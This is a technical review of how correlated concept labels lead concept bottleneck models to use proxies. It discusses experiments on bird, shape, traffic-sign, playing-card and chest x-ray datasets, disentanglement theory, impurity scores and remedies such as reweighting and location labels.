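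Across the 75 trained models in Debole and colleagues' paper, the concept score was strongly correlated with disentanglement (rank correlation 0.86) and with impurity (−0.76), which measures unwanted relations between the learned concepts. The abstract's statement that concept accuracy and concept quality "are not strongly correlated" does hold for leakage, which was not correlated with disentanglement or impurity either.

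Even if concept accuracy correlated highly with disentanglement, it wouldn't be a safe guide on CUB. Debole and colleagues note that measuring disentanglement reliably requires data in which the concepts vary independently in many ways. A network that recognised every species and looked up its attributes would output CUB's labels exactly, so it would have perfect concept accuracy, practically no impurity, and as much disentanglement as the labels themselves.

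## What correlation between two attributes does to a concept model

When two concepts usually occur together, a network can predict one by detecting only the other. Suppose a network recognises yellow breasts perfectly, uses no information from the belly, and predicts "yellow belly" whenever the breast is yellow. The breast is then a proxy for the belly, and the network's accuracy on bellies depends only on how often the two labels agree.

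### How well a proxy scores

When each concept is present in half of the images, the labels of two concepts with correlation r differ in (1 − r)/2 of the images. The proxy is wrong on exactly these discordant images, so

accuracy of the proxy = 1 − (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

If two concepts each appear in half the images and their correlation is r = 0.9, a network that predicts the first concept by perfectly detecting the second will be 95% accurate. The same network scores 50%, no better than guessing, on images in which the two concepts are uncorrelated, and 0% on images that contain only one of them.

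A real network may learn something about bellies and rely on the breast for the rest. Let A be its accuracy on concordant images, where both concepts are present or both are absent, and D its accuracy on discordant ones. Then

accuracy = (1 + r)/2 · A + (1 − r)/2 · D

| Network | Test data with r = 0.9 | Uncorrelated test data | Discordant images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects bellies perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
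| Partly learned (A = 99%, D = 60%) | 97% | 80% | 60% |
| Uses the breast as a proxy | 95% | 50% | 0% |

The three networks score almost the same on an ordinary test set because only 5% of its images are discordant. The proxy is even more accurate for rarer concepts. If each concept is present in a tenth of the images, a proxy at r = 0.9 is right 98.2% of the time, which is above the average concept accuracy of bottleneck models on CUB.

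Discordant images have just as little influence on training. Once a network detects yellow breasts, learning what a yellow belly looks like can improve its belly predictions on only one image in 20.

### Correlated pairs in bird photographs

Heidemann and colleagues looked for this pattern on CUB. They trained only the concept encoder, using the usual 112 attributes and five random starts. For each pair of concepts, they compared balanced accuracy on concordant and discordant test photographs. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on images with the concept and on images without it, so always predicting "absent" scores no better than chance.

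Accuracy on discordant photographs fell as the correlation rose, and the gap was widest when the correlation was close to 1 or −1. The pattern reversed for negative correlations, as one would expect if the network uses signs that a bird is small to predict that it isn't medium-sized. There is much less evidence for strong negative correlations, with only one pair below −0.6 compared with 119 pairs at 0.6 or more.

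The gap is only a rough measure of how much the network uses one concept as a proxy for the other. A network that recognises the species and infers its attributes from that also gets discordant photographs right, so the comparison can't detect this shortcut. On the other hand, some discordant labels are probably doubtful. If a species is labelled as having a yellow breast but no yellow belly only because the votes were 55% and 45%, the network may be right about some of the photographs counted as errors.

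### Torus and icosphere

CUB has no uncorrelated test set, but Heidemann and colleagues had one for their rendered scenes. They trained three networks at each level of correlation between torus and icosphere.

The networks recognised the torus equally well at every correlation. Accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, and with less training data it dropped at lower correlations. Heidemann and colleagues think this is partly because fewer discordant scenes remain. If the full training set has 10,000 scenes, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 500 discordant ones. With a fifth of the data, a correlation of 0.5 also leaves 500.

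This suggests that the number of discordant examples matters more than the correlation itself, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the two. A smaller training set also contains fewer icospheres of every kind, and the icosphere seems harder to learn than the torus even without correlation.

### One detector for two shapes

Heidemann and colleagues then made a dataset for each of the 15 possible pairs of shapes, with a correlation of 1 between the two shapes. The table gives the percentage accuracy on uncorrelated scenes. The sums are not in their paper but help to explain the results.

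| Pair | First shape | Second shape | Sum | Other shapes below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, sphere | 66.1 | 78.4 | 144.5 | |
| Cube, cylinder | 70.5 | 74.4 | 144.9 | |
| Cube, cone | 45.1 | 99.8 | 144.9 | Cylinder 80.7 |
| Cube, torus | 44.0 | 100.0 | 144.0 | Cylinder 77.2 |
| Cube, icosphere | 66.2 | 76.9 | 143.1 | |
| Sphere, cylinder | 71.7 | 70.9 | 142.6 | |
| Sphere, cone | 52.0 | 91.1 | 143.1 | |
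| Sphere, torus | 43.3 | 99.3 | 142.6 | Icosphere 84.8 |
| Sphere, icosphere | 72.5 | 72.0 | 144.5 | |
| Cylinder, cone | 44.5 | 98.5 | 143.0 | Cube 74.2 |
| Cylinder, torus | 46.9 | 99.3 | 146.2 | Cube 74.6 |
| Cylinder, icosphere | 70.3 | 73.6 | 143.9 | |
| Cone, torus | 67.2 | 77.5 | 144.7 | |
| Cone, icosphere | 87.1 | 57.8 | 144.9 | |
| Torus, icosphere | 99.5 | 43.1 | 142.6 | Sphere 82.3 |

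For torus and icosphere, the torus stays at 99.5% while the icosphere drops to 43.1%. In other pairs, such as cube and sphere, both drop. According to Heidemann and colleagues, the network either learns one concept or learns both to a limited extent.

The sums suggest that both outcomes have the same cause. At a correlation of 1, the two shapes have identical labels in every training scene, so training does not teach the network to answer the two questions differently. If it always gives the same answer to both, it is right about exactly one shape in each discordant scene and can be right about both in each concordant one. If it is right about both in every concordant scene, the two accuracies add up to 100% plus the share of concordant scenes, whichever shape the network responds to.

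With no correlation and each shape in half of the scenes, the sum would be 150%. The actual sums are all a little lower, probably because of how the scenes were drawn. If each scene contains two, three or four different shapes chosen at random from the six, a given pair appears together in 1/15, 1/5 or 2/5 of the scenes, which averages 2/9 instead of 1/4. Then 44% of the scenes are concordant, and the predicted sum is 144%. Heidemann and colleagues don't state that they chose the shapes this way, but it would also explain why a shape can score below 50%, since a pure proxy would score 44% and the icosphere scored 43.1%.

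When accuracy drops for both shapes in a pair, the results are consistent with a detector that responds to either shape. Such a detector would be wrong about the cube only in scenes with a cylinder and no cube. These make up 28% of scenes, so it would score 72% on the cube, and the same on the cylinder. The actual scores were 70.5% for the cube and 74.4% for the cylinder. If the network is such a detector, it has learned neither concept, even though both scores are well above chance.

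Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the torus and the cone usually stay accurate because their distinctive features make them easy to learn. When the two are paired with each other, accuracy drops to 67.2% for the cone and 77.5% for the torus.

### Damage outside the pair

Correlation between two shapes can also lower the network's accuracy on a third. When the cube always appears with a cone or a torus, the network doesn't learn the cube, and its accuracy on the cylinder drops to about 80%. When it fails to learn the cylinder, its accuracy on the cube drops in the same way. The sphere and the icosphere affect each other similarly but less severely.

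Heidemann and colleagues think that similar shapes share features, so features the network never learned for the cube are also missing for the cylinder. The training data may also contribute. If every cube appears beside a cone, no training example teaches the network that a cube without a cone isn't a cylinder.

Someone who checks a dataset by listing its correlated pairs would get no warning about the cylinder, because its labels are uncorrelated with those of every other shape.

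### Three diagnostics and their weak points

Most real datasets have no uncorrelated test set, so Heidemann and colleagues propose three other checks. They try these on a model trained with half of the data and a correlation of 0.89 between torus and icosphere. Its accuracy on test scenes with the same correlation didn't reveal the problem with the icosphere, but all three checks did.

Concept removal deletes the concept from the image and measures the share of correctly detected examples for which the prediction changes from "present" to "absent". This is easy for rendered scenes, which one can redraw without the icosphere, but photographs usually need manual editing. In one CUB example, the network still predicted the colour, length and shape of a bird's bill with high confidence after the bill had been removed. For two of these three concepts, its confidence stayed high even when the whole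 head was removed.

A network can pass the check of whether deleting an object changes its prediction for the wrong reason. If it predicts "icosphere" only when the image contains both an icosphere and a torus, deleting the icosphere changes the prediction, but the network would also miss an icosphere on its own. The edit itself may also make a photograph look odd enough to change the prediction.

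The pointing game counts a hit when the most important point on a saliency map lies inside an outline of the concept in the image, and the score is the share of hits. It needs outlines, which CUB and GTSRB lack for their concepts, and it depends on the saliency method being right. Heidemann and colleagues advise using it only alongside other checks. It also uses just one point, so a network that relies equally on the torus and the icosphere could still score a hit.

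The third check compares concordant and discordant images, as was done for CUB. It requires only labels, but a highly correlated pair of attributes may have few or no discordant images. With ten such images and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. A good result also rules out only the second concept as a proxy, because the network may be using a third feature that varies independently of that concept.

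### The numerals 1 and 2 on traffic signs

In GTSRB, only two of the 18 usable pairs had a correlation of at least 0.6. Heidemann and colleagues examined the most correlated pair, the numerals 1 and 2, with a correlation of 0.64, and the checks gave contradictory results.

Accuracy on the numeral 1 was similar for concordant and discordant images, while accuracy on the numeral 2 was lower for discordant ones. This suggests that the network learned the 1 properly and the 2 less well. But erasing the 1 from an image hardly changed the prediction for either numeral, whereas erasing the 2 changed both, which suggests that the network relies on the 2 and largely ignores the 1.

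Heidemann and colleagues suspect that the network uses other features that pairwise correlations don't capture. The predictions without the 2 also varied widely between the five trained models, so some models may use neither numeral.

One such feature may be the number of digits in the speed limit. In GTSRB, the numerals 1 and 2 appear only on the 20, 100 and 120 signs, so every discordant image shows either a 20 or a 100. A network could get the numeral 1 right on all of them by checking for three digits, without reading the 1. It would then pass the accuracy check and fail the removal check, as happened here. A good score on discordant images can therefore be misleading. Digit counting doesn't explain the whole result, though, since a network that only counted digits would not depend on the 2 in particular.

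### Playing cards

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024). Each of their images shows three playing cards on a random background. The concepts are the cards, and the task is to name the Three Card Poker hand they form.

The three datasets contain 10,000 images each. In "random cards", any three of the 52 cards can appear together. In "poker cards", the six types of hand are equally common, so some cards occur together more often than others. In "class-level poker cards", each type of hand always consists of the same three cards, so only 11 cards and six combinations appear. In all three datasets, every card labelled as present is visible in the image.

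Concept accuracy was above 99.8% on each dataset, so it did not reveal a difference. To see which parts of an image the models used, Furby and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network and assigns each pixel a positive or negative share of it. They measured how much of the positive relevance fell on the right card.

For random cards and poker cards, the figure was between 70% and 80% for most concepts. For an ordinary network trained without concept labels, it was 30% to 40%, about what an even spread of relevance over three cards would give. So a standard bottleneck model can learn to use the right part of the input without anyone marking that part in training.

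The random cards have almost no correlation. For example, an image that contains the four of clubs has a 2 in 51 chance of also containing the ten of hearts, so about 96% of the images with the four of clubs are discordant for that pair. The poker cards show that some correlation does little harm.

With class-level cards, most concepts were predicted from the wrong parts of the image, even though concept accuracy was between 99.98% and 100%. The exceptions were the four of clubs and the four of spades.

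| Hand | Cards |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2 of hearts, 3 of hearts, 4 of hearts |
| Three of a kind | 4 of clubs, 4 of diamonds, 4 of spades |
| Straight | 3 of hearts, 4 of clubs, 5 of diamonds |
| Flush | 4 of diamonds, 6 of diamonds, 9 of diamonds |
| Pair | 5 of clubs, 5 of diamonds, 10 of hearts |
| High card | 4 of spades, 5 of diamonds, 10 of hearts |

Furby and colleagues explain the exceptions by the variety of cards that appear beside them. One can check this by calculating the correlations, assuming that the six hands are equally common. The four of clubs and the four of spades each appear in two hands and share one of them, so their correlation is

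(1/6 − 1/3 × 1/3) / (1/3 × 2/3) = 0.25

Neither of these two cards correlates more strongly than that with any other card. Each of the other nine has a correlation of at least 0.63 with some card. The 2 and 4 of hearts always appear together, as do the 6 and 9 of diamonds. The explanation therefore fits all 11 cards, though 11 cards in one design are too few to establish a threshold. The icosphere withstood much higher correlations, perhaps because its discordant scenes contained many different combinations of the other shapes.

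The network could also have predicted the 4 of clubs perfectly from other cards, because it is present whenever the 3 of hearts appears with the 5 of diamonds, or the 4 of diamonds with the 4 of spades. The network apparently used the card itself because that was easier, so a network may not learn a shortcut even when its dataset allows one.

The five of clubs shows how a relevance score can mislead. Most of the relevance for the five of clubs fell on the right card, but some of the relevance for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts fell on its pixels too. The five of clubs appears only in the pair hand, so the network seems to have used it to recognise the whole hand. Checking one concept at a time would have counted the five of clubs as learned, and the pointing game has the same weakness.

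### Which properties of the labels helped

Furby and colleagues conclude that it is critical for concept labels to match what is visible and for the data to include a wide variety of concept combinations. They recommend instance-level labels because these make both easier to achieve.

The card experiment supports the second property much better than the first. The model used the wrong regions when there were only six combinations, even though the labels were accurate, so accurate labels are not enough. But all three datasets had accurate labels, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy matters. The class-level dataset also had fewer cards than the others, so correlation was not the only difference between the datasets.

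The evidence from real images is weaker. Furby and colleagues also used CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest x-rays labelled for findings such as fractures and fluid in the lungs. A program extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, so some are wrong. For a class-level version, they kept the most common combination of three, four or five findings.

The model highlighted different regions for different findings when trained with the original labels, but much the same region for every finding in an image when trained with the class-level labels. At best, slightly less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the areas that radiologists had outlined. The original labels led to better scores for some findings, including collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), and worse ones for others, such as lung opacity. Furby and colleagues reply that a model which uses the opacity for every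 finding will score well on opacity for the wrong reason. This is plausible, since the same thing happened with the five of clubs, but it's hard to call the model with the original labels a success when its concept accuracy was only about 75%.

### More combinations, and attributes without labels

Raman and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly by training models on between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in a dataset. For each concept, they compared images with the same label and recorded the largest difference in the predicted probability, then averaged these differences over the concepts. A model that responds only to the concept should show little difference.

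The difference shrank as the number of combinations grew. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 for drawings with eight shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. But leaving out combinations also leaves out images, and on CUB it removes whole species from training, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. Keeping the number of images fixed would show whether this is so. The robot generator of Skirzyński and colleagues makes that possible because it lets researchers set how often each combination of body parts appears.

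All these experiments use labelled concepts. A concept can also be correlated with an unlabelled attribute, and then no one can sort the images into concordant and discordant ones. Some newer experiments control such correlations in artificial numerical data. *Concept frustration* (2026) varies the correlation between labelled and unlabelled concepts while keeping the correlations among the labelled ones fixed.

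*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses five labelled concepts and a varying number of unlabelled ones. In one condition, all the concepts are independent, and in another, any of them can be correlated. A third condition keeps the correlations within the labelled group and within the unlabelled group but removes those between the two groups. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the unlabelled concepts, which is impossible with CUB's photographs.

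A simpler design in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives three underlying variables the same adjustable correlation with one another.

Changing the training scheme or the architecture doesn't necessarily help. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that an encoder trained only on concept labels can still confuse strongly correlated concepts. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) finds that when parts appear in combinations that were absent from training, concept embedding models infer one concept from another, much as jointly trained bottleneck models do. Bader and colleagues studied such combinations using edited images of birds.

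## When correlated attributes can be separated

Networks can sometimes separate correlated attributes. With the full training set, networks recognised the icosphere well until its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9. Whether a network can learn two attributes separately depends on its training examples and on what "separately" means. Researchers use "disentangled" for two properties, and accurate detectors of correlated attributes can have only one of them.

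### Two meanings of "disentangled"

A representation is disentangled in the statistical sense if its parts are independent, so that the value of one gives no information about another. It is disentangled in the functional sense if each part responds only to its own attribute. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) describe the functional sense as the common intuition in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, although no formal definition is widely accepted. The methods they studied are meant to achieve functional disentanglement by making the parts statistically independent.

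This can't work for correlated attributes. If a breast detector and a belly detector are always right, their outputs equal the labels and have the same correlation r. Independent outputs must therefore contain errors. Suppose each detector answers "yellow" for half of the images. If the answers are independent, they differ in half of the images, but the labels differ in only (1 − r)/2. At least one detector is then wrong in at least

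1/2 − (1 − r)/2 = r/2

of the images, which is 45% at r = 0.9.

The functional sense does not have this drawback. A belly detector that uses only the belly gives the same answer whatever the colour of the breast, even if the two colours nearly always match. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) allow attributes to be correlated through a shared cause, as breast and belly colour are through species, when neither affects the other. They define a unit as disentangled if fixing its own attribute fixes its value, whatever the other attributes are. They also require the value to move in one direction as the attribute increases, and they call the two conditions together "alignment".

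### Scores that allow for correlation

Many disentanglement scores penalize any dependence between concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* that this makes little sense for concepts such as CUB's, whose true labels are highly correlated. Their oracle impurity score therefore compares how well a concept's unit predicts the other concepts with how well its true label predicts them.

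For k concepts, they train a small network to predict the label of concept j from the unit for concept i, and record its AUROC. Doing this for every pair gives a k × k matrix, π(predicted). Using the true label of concept i in place of the unit gives a second matrix, π(true). The score is

OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(predicted) − π(true)‖

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 0 means that the units predict one another's concepts exactly as well as the true labels do, and 1 is the maximum.

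The niche impurity score is meant to detect information about a concept that is spread over several units. For each concept, it excludes the units whose correlation with that concept exceeds a threshold and measures how well the remaining units predict the concept. It then averages these results over concepts and thresholds. Because the score has no baseline from the true labels, correlated labels can raise it even when every unit is pure.

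To test the scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made two artificial sets of predictions for five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure set, each value was a random number above 0.95 for a present concept and below 0.05 for an absent one. In the impure set, each value's exact position within those ranges also encoded the other four concepts. Both sets had the same yes-or-no answers.

| Score | Pure | Impure |
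|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity (lower is better) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Niche impurity (lower is better) | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

The two established disentanglement scores barely changed. The impurity scores also differed between trained models of similar accuracy. In two bottleneck models for drawn shapes, random corrections improved the answers of the purer model and worsened those of the other.

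But a score that allows for correlation is also less sensitive to proxies. Suppose two concepts are balanced and a network uses the breast as a perfect proxy for the belly. At a correlation of r, one true label predicts the other with an AUROC of (1 + r)/2, which is 0.95 at r = 0.9. The network's "belly" unit therefore predicts the breast label with an AUROC of 1 instead of 0.95, and the belly label with 0.95 instead of 1. This gives an oracle impurity score of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 7%, close to the 4.7% of the pure predictions above. The same network would score 71% on uncorrelated test images and 0 at r = 1, so a low score on correlated test data doesn't rule out a proxy.

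### What the labels can distinguish

If yellow breasts and yellow bellies always occur together in the training images, a perfect breast detector and a perfect belly detector give equal outputs for every image. Any loss that compares outputs with labels then has the same value if the detectors swap places, or if the breast detector supplies both outputs. The species labels don't help either, because the label predictor receives the same numbers in each case. Separating the two concepts requires an inductive bias in the network, data from elsewhere, or another kind of supervision.

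If the correlation is below 1, the detectors also disagree on the discordant images. As predictors of "yellow belly", they differ in loss by

loss(breast detector) − loss(belly detector) = Σ over discordant images [L(breast output, belly label) − L(belly output, belly label)]

All other terms cancel, so the discordant images contain all the information that distinguishes the two detectors.

Using breast colour as a proxy removes most of the loss. The usual logarithmic loss is 0.69 per image if the network predicts 50% every time. At r = 0.9, predicting 95% for yellow breasts and 5% for others reduces it to 0.20. At r = 0.99, the best prediction from breast colour alone reduces it to 0.03. To remove the rest, the network has to learn from the discordant images, which make up 5% of the data at r = 0.9 and 0.5% at r = 0.99. A large network may just memorise them.

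### Do architecture and pretraining settle the matter?

A defender of concept models could reply that a network's architecture and pretraining favour some of the functions that fit its training data, perhaps the right ones. The playing-card experiment of Furby and colleagues gives this some support, because the network recognised the four of clubs from the card itself, although other cards would have predicted it perfectly.

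However, a network's preference for certain features doesn't determine which label each feature belongs to, because the words "torus" and "icosphere" aren't among its inputs. If the two labels are identical and training treats both outputs alike, a preference for the torus makes both outputs detect the torus, which is roughly what Heidemann and colleagues found.

They also trained a separate network for each concept. For a fully correlated pair, both networks receive identical images with identical labels, so the data do not determine which shape each network learns. A shared network had scored 70.3% on the cylinder and 73.6% on the icosphere. The separate networks scored 84.6% and 57.9%, so the total was almost unchanged.

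Pretraining can help to the extent that the pretraining data separate the attributes. For example, an image-text model may have been trained on pictures of white-bellied birds with yellow breasts, along with captions that mention the belly. But in the tests by Bader and colleagues, such models still often predicted a bird's usual attribute after an edit had replaced it. Ordinary image pretraining wasn't enough on CUB either, since the encoder that did worse on discordant photographs of highly correlated pairs was a pretrained Inception-v3 network.

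More evidence comes from models that share a pretrained network. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained ten bottleneck models at once on a single image network whose weights they froze. Each model had its own small set of adjustable weights, and a penalty pushed the models' concept predictions apart. The models had to stay within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model in both task and concept accuracy. (The "Rashomon set" is the set of all models that are about equally accurate.)

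For each model, Feng and colleagues listed the ten concepts that most influenced its answers. If all the models relied on the same concepts, the combined list would contain ten. It contained 63 on CUB and 59 on AwA2. One model recognised beavers partly by their teeth and small size, while another relied mostly on what beavers lack, such as stripes. Models trained from different random starts, without the penalty, still gave combined lists of 51 and 43, although they trained all the weights in those models.

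The choice between similarly accurate models can affect fairness. The ten models predicted wavy hair in CelebA with similar accuracy, but a measure of unequal treatment of young and older faces ranged from 0.001 to 0.059.

So neither the data nor the pretrained network determines which concepts a model relies on. It's less clear that the concept units themselves detect different things. Two models that each match 95% of the labels must agree on at least 90% of their yes-or-no answers, so much of the difference may lie in the size of the scores. Feng and colleagues didn't test the models on discordant images, which would show whether some use proxies that others avoid.

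### What representation learning found

Researchers studying disentangled representations have often tried to work without any labels. They usually use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called codes, and learns to reconstruct the image from them.

Locatello and colleagues proved that this can't work without assumptions about the model and the data, even for independent attributes. Suppose size and brightness are independent and follow the same bell curve. Then

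(size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2

are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model that uses these two mixed codes can generate exactly the same images, so the images don't reveal which pair of codes is the intended one. The theorem extends this to independent attributes with other continuous distributions.

The theorem doesn't apply to concept bottleneck models because they have labels. But if two labels always coincide, the labels don't determine which mixture of the two attributes is right, so the model can't separate that pair any better than a model without labels.

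Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength of regularisation together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that different scores don't always agree on what counts as disentangled.

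These experiments used independent attributes. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020), Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained 4,260 models on drawn images in which two attributes were correlated. They also proved that when attributes are correlated, a VAE that assumes independent codes must be entangled if it fits the data perfectly. In their example, a model with separate, independent codes for foot length and body height would generate many tall people with tiny feet, who are rare in the data.

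The entanglement takes a predictable form. If two attributes have equal variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated whatever the correlation between the attributes:

Cov(c1 + c2, c1 − c2) = Var(c1) − Var(c2) = 0

When height and foot size are correlated, a VAE that prefers independent codes can use one code for overall size and another for foot size relative to height. Träuble and colleagues found this pattern with strongly correlated attributes. One code followed the direction in which both attributes increased together, and the other captured variation across that direction.

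The entanglement score measures how hard it is to separate two attributes. In Shapes3D, correlating an object's size with the viewing angle raised the score from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.13 with a weak one, 0.26 with a stronger one and 0.38 with the strongest. The score for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was much smaller in two other datasets, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 in one and from 0.16 to 0.20 in the other.

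Träuble and colleagues undid much of the mixing with a few labels. They fitted a linear regression that predicted the two attributes from the two mixed codes of a trained VAE. With 100 labelled images, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only slightly further, to 0.15. The VAE had evidently kept the information about both attributes, but in mixed form. It could also reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in its training data.

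This result is encouraging, but it doesn't transfer directly to bird attributes. Size and angle have many possible values, so most images depart at least slightly from the usual relation between them. With yes-or-no labels and r = 0.9, only about five of 100 images would have one attribute without the other. The linear repair also failed for some attributes without a natural order, such as colour categories.

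Träuble and colleagues had even better results with pairs of images that differed in just one attribute. The pairs didn't have to be labelled with the attribute that differed, and many models became perfectly disentangled even under strong correlation. For yes-or-no concepts, however, these pairs require discordant images too. If two photographs differ only in belly colour, the breast must match the belly in one and not in the other.

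*Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) compared concept bottleneck models with methods from this field, using drawn shapes whose attributes were independent. The bottleneck models needed fewer labels overall, but both they and VAEs trained on image pairs needed almost 40% of the training images to be labelled before their average concept accuracy exceeded 60%. The repair experiment used far fewer labels, but its task was easier, since Träuble and colleagues only had to unmix two codes that the VAE had already learned.

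A third method, which extracts concepts from a network already trained on the task, used only 500 labelled images. It worked well for concepts that determined the task's answer and worse for those that mattered less. Kazhdan and colleagues also found that VAEs neglect "quiet" concepts, which change few pixels, when "loud" ones such as an object's position vary a lot. Bottleneck models had this problem much less. In correlated data, a model would presumably also be more likely to use a loud concept as a proxy for a quiet one than the reverse.

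### Giving discordant samples more weight

If discordant images are rare, one can count each of them more heavily in the loss. With balanced concepts, a share (1 + r)/2 of the images is concordant and (1 − r)/2 is discordant. A weight w makes the two groups count equally if

w · (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2, so w = (1 + r)/(1 − r)

Giving more weight to discordant images, which have only one of the two concepts, can remove the correlation between the labels. At r = 0.9, each discordant image must count as much as 19 other images if each concept appears in half the dataset, and about 32 if each appears in a tenth.

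Heidemann and colleagues tried various weights on their rendered scenes, using a separate network for each concept. The table gives accuracy on uncorrelated test scenes.

| Concept and its partner | r | Without weighting | With weighting | Weight used | Balancing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere, with torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% | 12 | 15.7 |
| Cube, with cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 12 | 17.2 |
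| Icosphere, with torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% | 14 | 32.3 |
| Cube, with cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% | 18 | 32.3 |

Weighting removed roughly half of the errors at the lower correlations and about a third at 0.94. The weights used at 0.94 were far below the balancing value, so the weighted labels were still correlated. A larger weight may not have helped, though, because weighting doesn't add any new images. A standard measure of how many equally weighted examples a weighted dataset is worth is (Σw)²/Σw². With N images and the balancing weight, this simplifies to

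N · (1 − r²)

Suppose two attributes each appear in half of 10,000 images, and the images are reweighted to make the attributes independent. The effective sample size is then about 2,260 if the original correlation was r = 0.88, and about 1,160 if it was r = 0.94. The weighted loss depends heavily on the few hundred images that have one attribute without the other, and the network can memorise those images.

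CUB would be harder because it has 6,216 pairs of concepts, and a photograph that is discordant for one pair is concordant for many others, so no single weight suits every pair. If the discordant photographs for a pair come from only three or four species, with a large weight the network may mostly learn to recognise those species. Choosing the weight is also difficult without an uncorrelated test set. Heidemann and colleagues present their results as initial results for scenes with a single correlated pair.

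### One network per concept

Heidemann and colleagues' separate networks still could not tell apart the shapes in fully correlated pairs, but they were more accurate on the other shapes. When the cube always appeared with the cone, accuracy on the cylinder was 80.7% in a shared network and 99.0% in a network of its own. When the torus always appeared with the icosphere, accuracy on the sphere rose from 82.3% to 99.5%.

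This supports their view that the damage came from shared features. The training scenes were the same in both cases, so the absence of cubes without cones can't have been the main reason for the errors on cylinders. The drawback is that CUB would need 112 networks. The near-constant "absent" answers in the tests by Bader and colleagues suggest that separate networks can also fail in other ways.

### Location labels and generated images

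Labelling where a concept appears in an image can separate two attributes even when they are perfectly correlated (r = 1). If the belly detector receives only the part of the photograph that shows the belly, it can't use the breast. CUB already records the positions of body parts. Heidemann and colleagues suggest providing positions for a few examples but leave this to future work. Positions would help separate breast colour from belly colour, but not two attributes in the same place, such as the belly's colour and its pattern.

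Generated images could supply the missing combinations. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) discusses testing a trained network on images with one concept changed, and such images could also serve as training data. Removing the correlation from a balanced dataset of N images requires r · N additional discordant images, so 10,000 images at r = 0.9 would need 9,000 more. Unlike weighting, this adds new examples, provided the generator hasn't learned the same correlation.

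Editing may also create a new shortcut. If the breast and belly differ in colour in every edited image, and the edits leave a slightly odd texture, a network can detect the breast colour and reverse its answer whenever it finds that texture. It would then label the belly correctly in every training image without using it. Editing some images without changing whether the breast and belly match would remove this shortcut. Heidemann and colleagues propose synthetic data with independent concepts but report no results for training on it.

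### GlanceNets

GlanceNet, a model by Marconato and colleagues, combines a VAE with concept labels. It uses one group of codes for named concepts and another for everything else needed to reconstruct the image. A linear classifier predicts the answer from the concept codes alone. Labels for some of the examples tie these codes to their concepts.

The model also gives each class its own typical set of codes. Codes can therefore be correlated across classes, which avoids part of the conflict that Träuble and colleagues identified between correlated attributes and a VAE whose prior treats codes as independent. Training the model to redraw the image favours codes that retain both breast and belly colour, but it doesn't determine which code represents which colour. That still depends on the labels, which can't distinguish the two when they are perfectly correlated (r = 1).

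According to Marconato and colleagues, GlanceNets align better with the true attributes than earlier concept models and are about as accurate. A later paper, *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), lists GlanceNets' need for a moderate number of concept labels as one of their main downsides. GlanceNets also give no answer when an image is far from every known class or when they can't reconstruct it well. This may protect users from false answers about an unfamiliar bird, but it doesn't tell them the bird's attributes, such as its belly colour.

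### Correlation as knowledge

Correlation between attributes can also be useful, though all these remedies treat it as a nuisance. Someone who learns that a hidden bird has a yellow breast should think it more likely that its belly is yellow too. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues argue in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) that a concept model should make the same kind of inference. If a user corrects a yellow warbler's main colour to yellow, the model should also raise its estimate for a yellow crown, which a standard bottleneck model would leave unchanged.

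Their model predicts a joint normal distribution over the concepts' raw scores, with a mean μ for each concept and a covariance for each pair. If the user's correction moves the score of concept 1 from μ1 to s1, the mean for concept 2 becomes

μ2 + (Cov(1, 2)/Var(1)) · (s1 − μ1)

Suppose the breast and belly scores both start at −1, a probability of 27%, and have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. If a correction moves the breast score to 2, the belly score moves to −1 + 0.8 · 3 = 1.4, a probability of 80%. To keep such shifts reasonable, Vandenhirtz and colleagues limit how far a correction can move a score and make sure the score never moves in the wrong direction.

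If the bird has a white belly, however, the same update turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. The model can avoid this by predicting a separate covariance for each photograph. When the belly is plainly visible, there is little uncertainty about it, so the breast should hardly affect the estimate. A simpler version uses one covariance for all photographs, so it can't make this adjustment.

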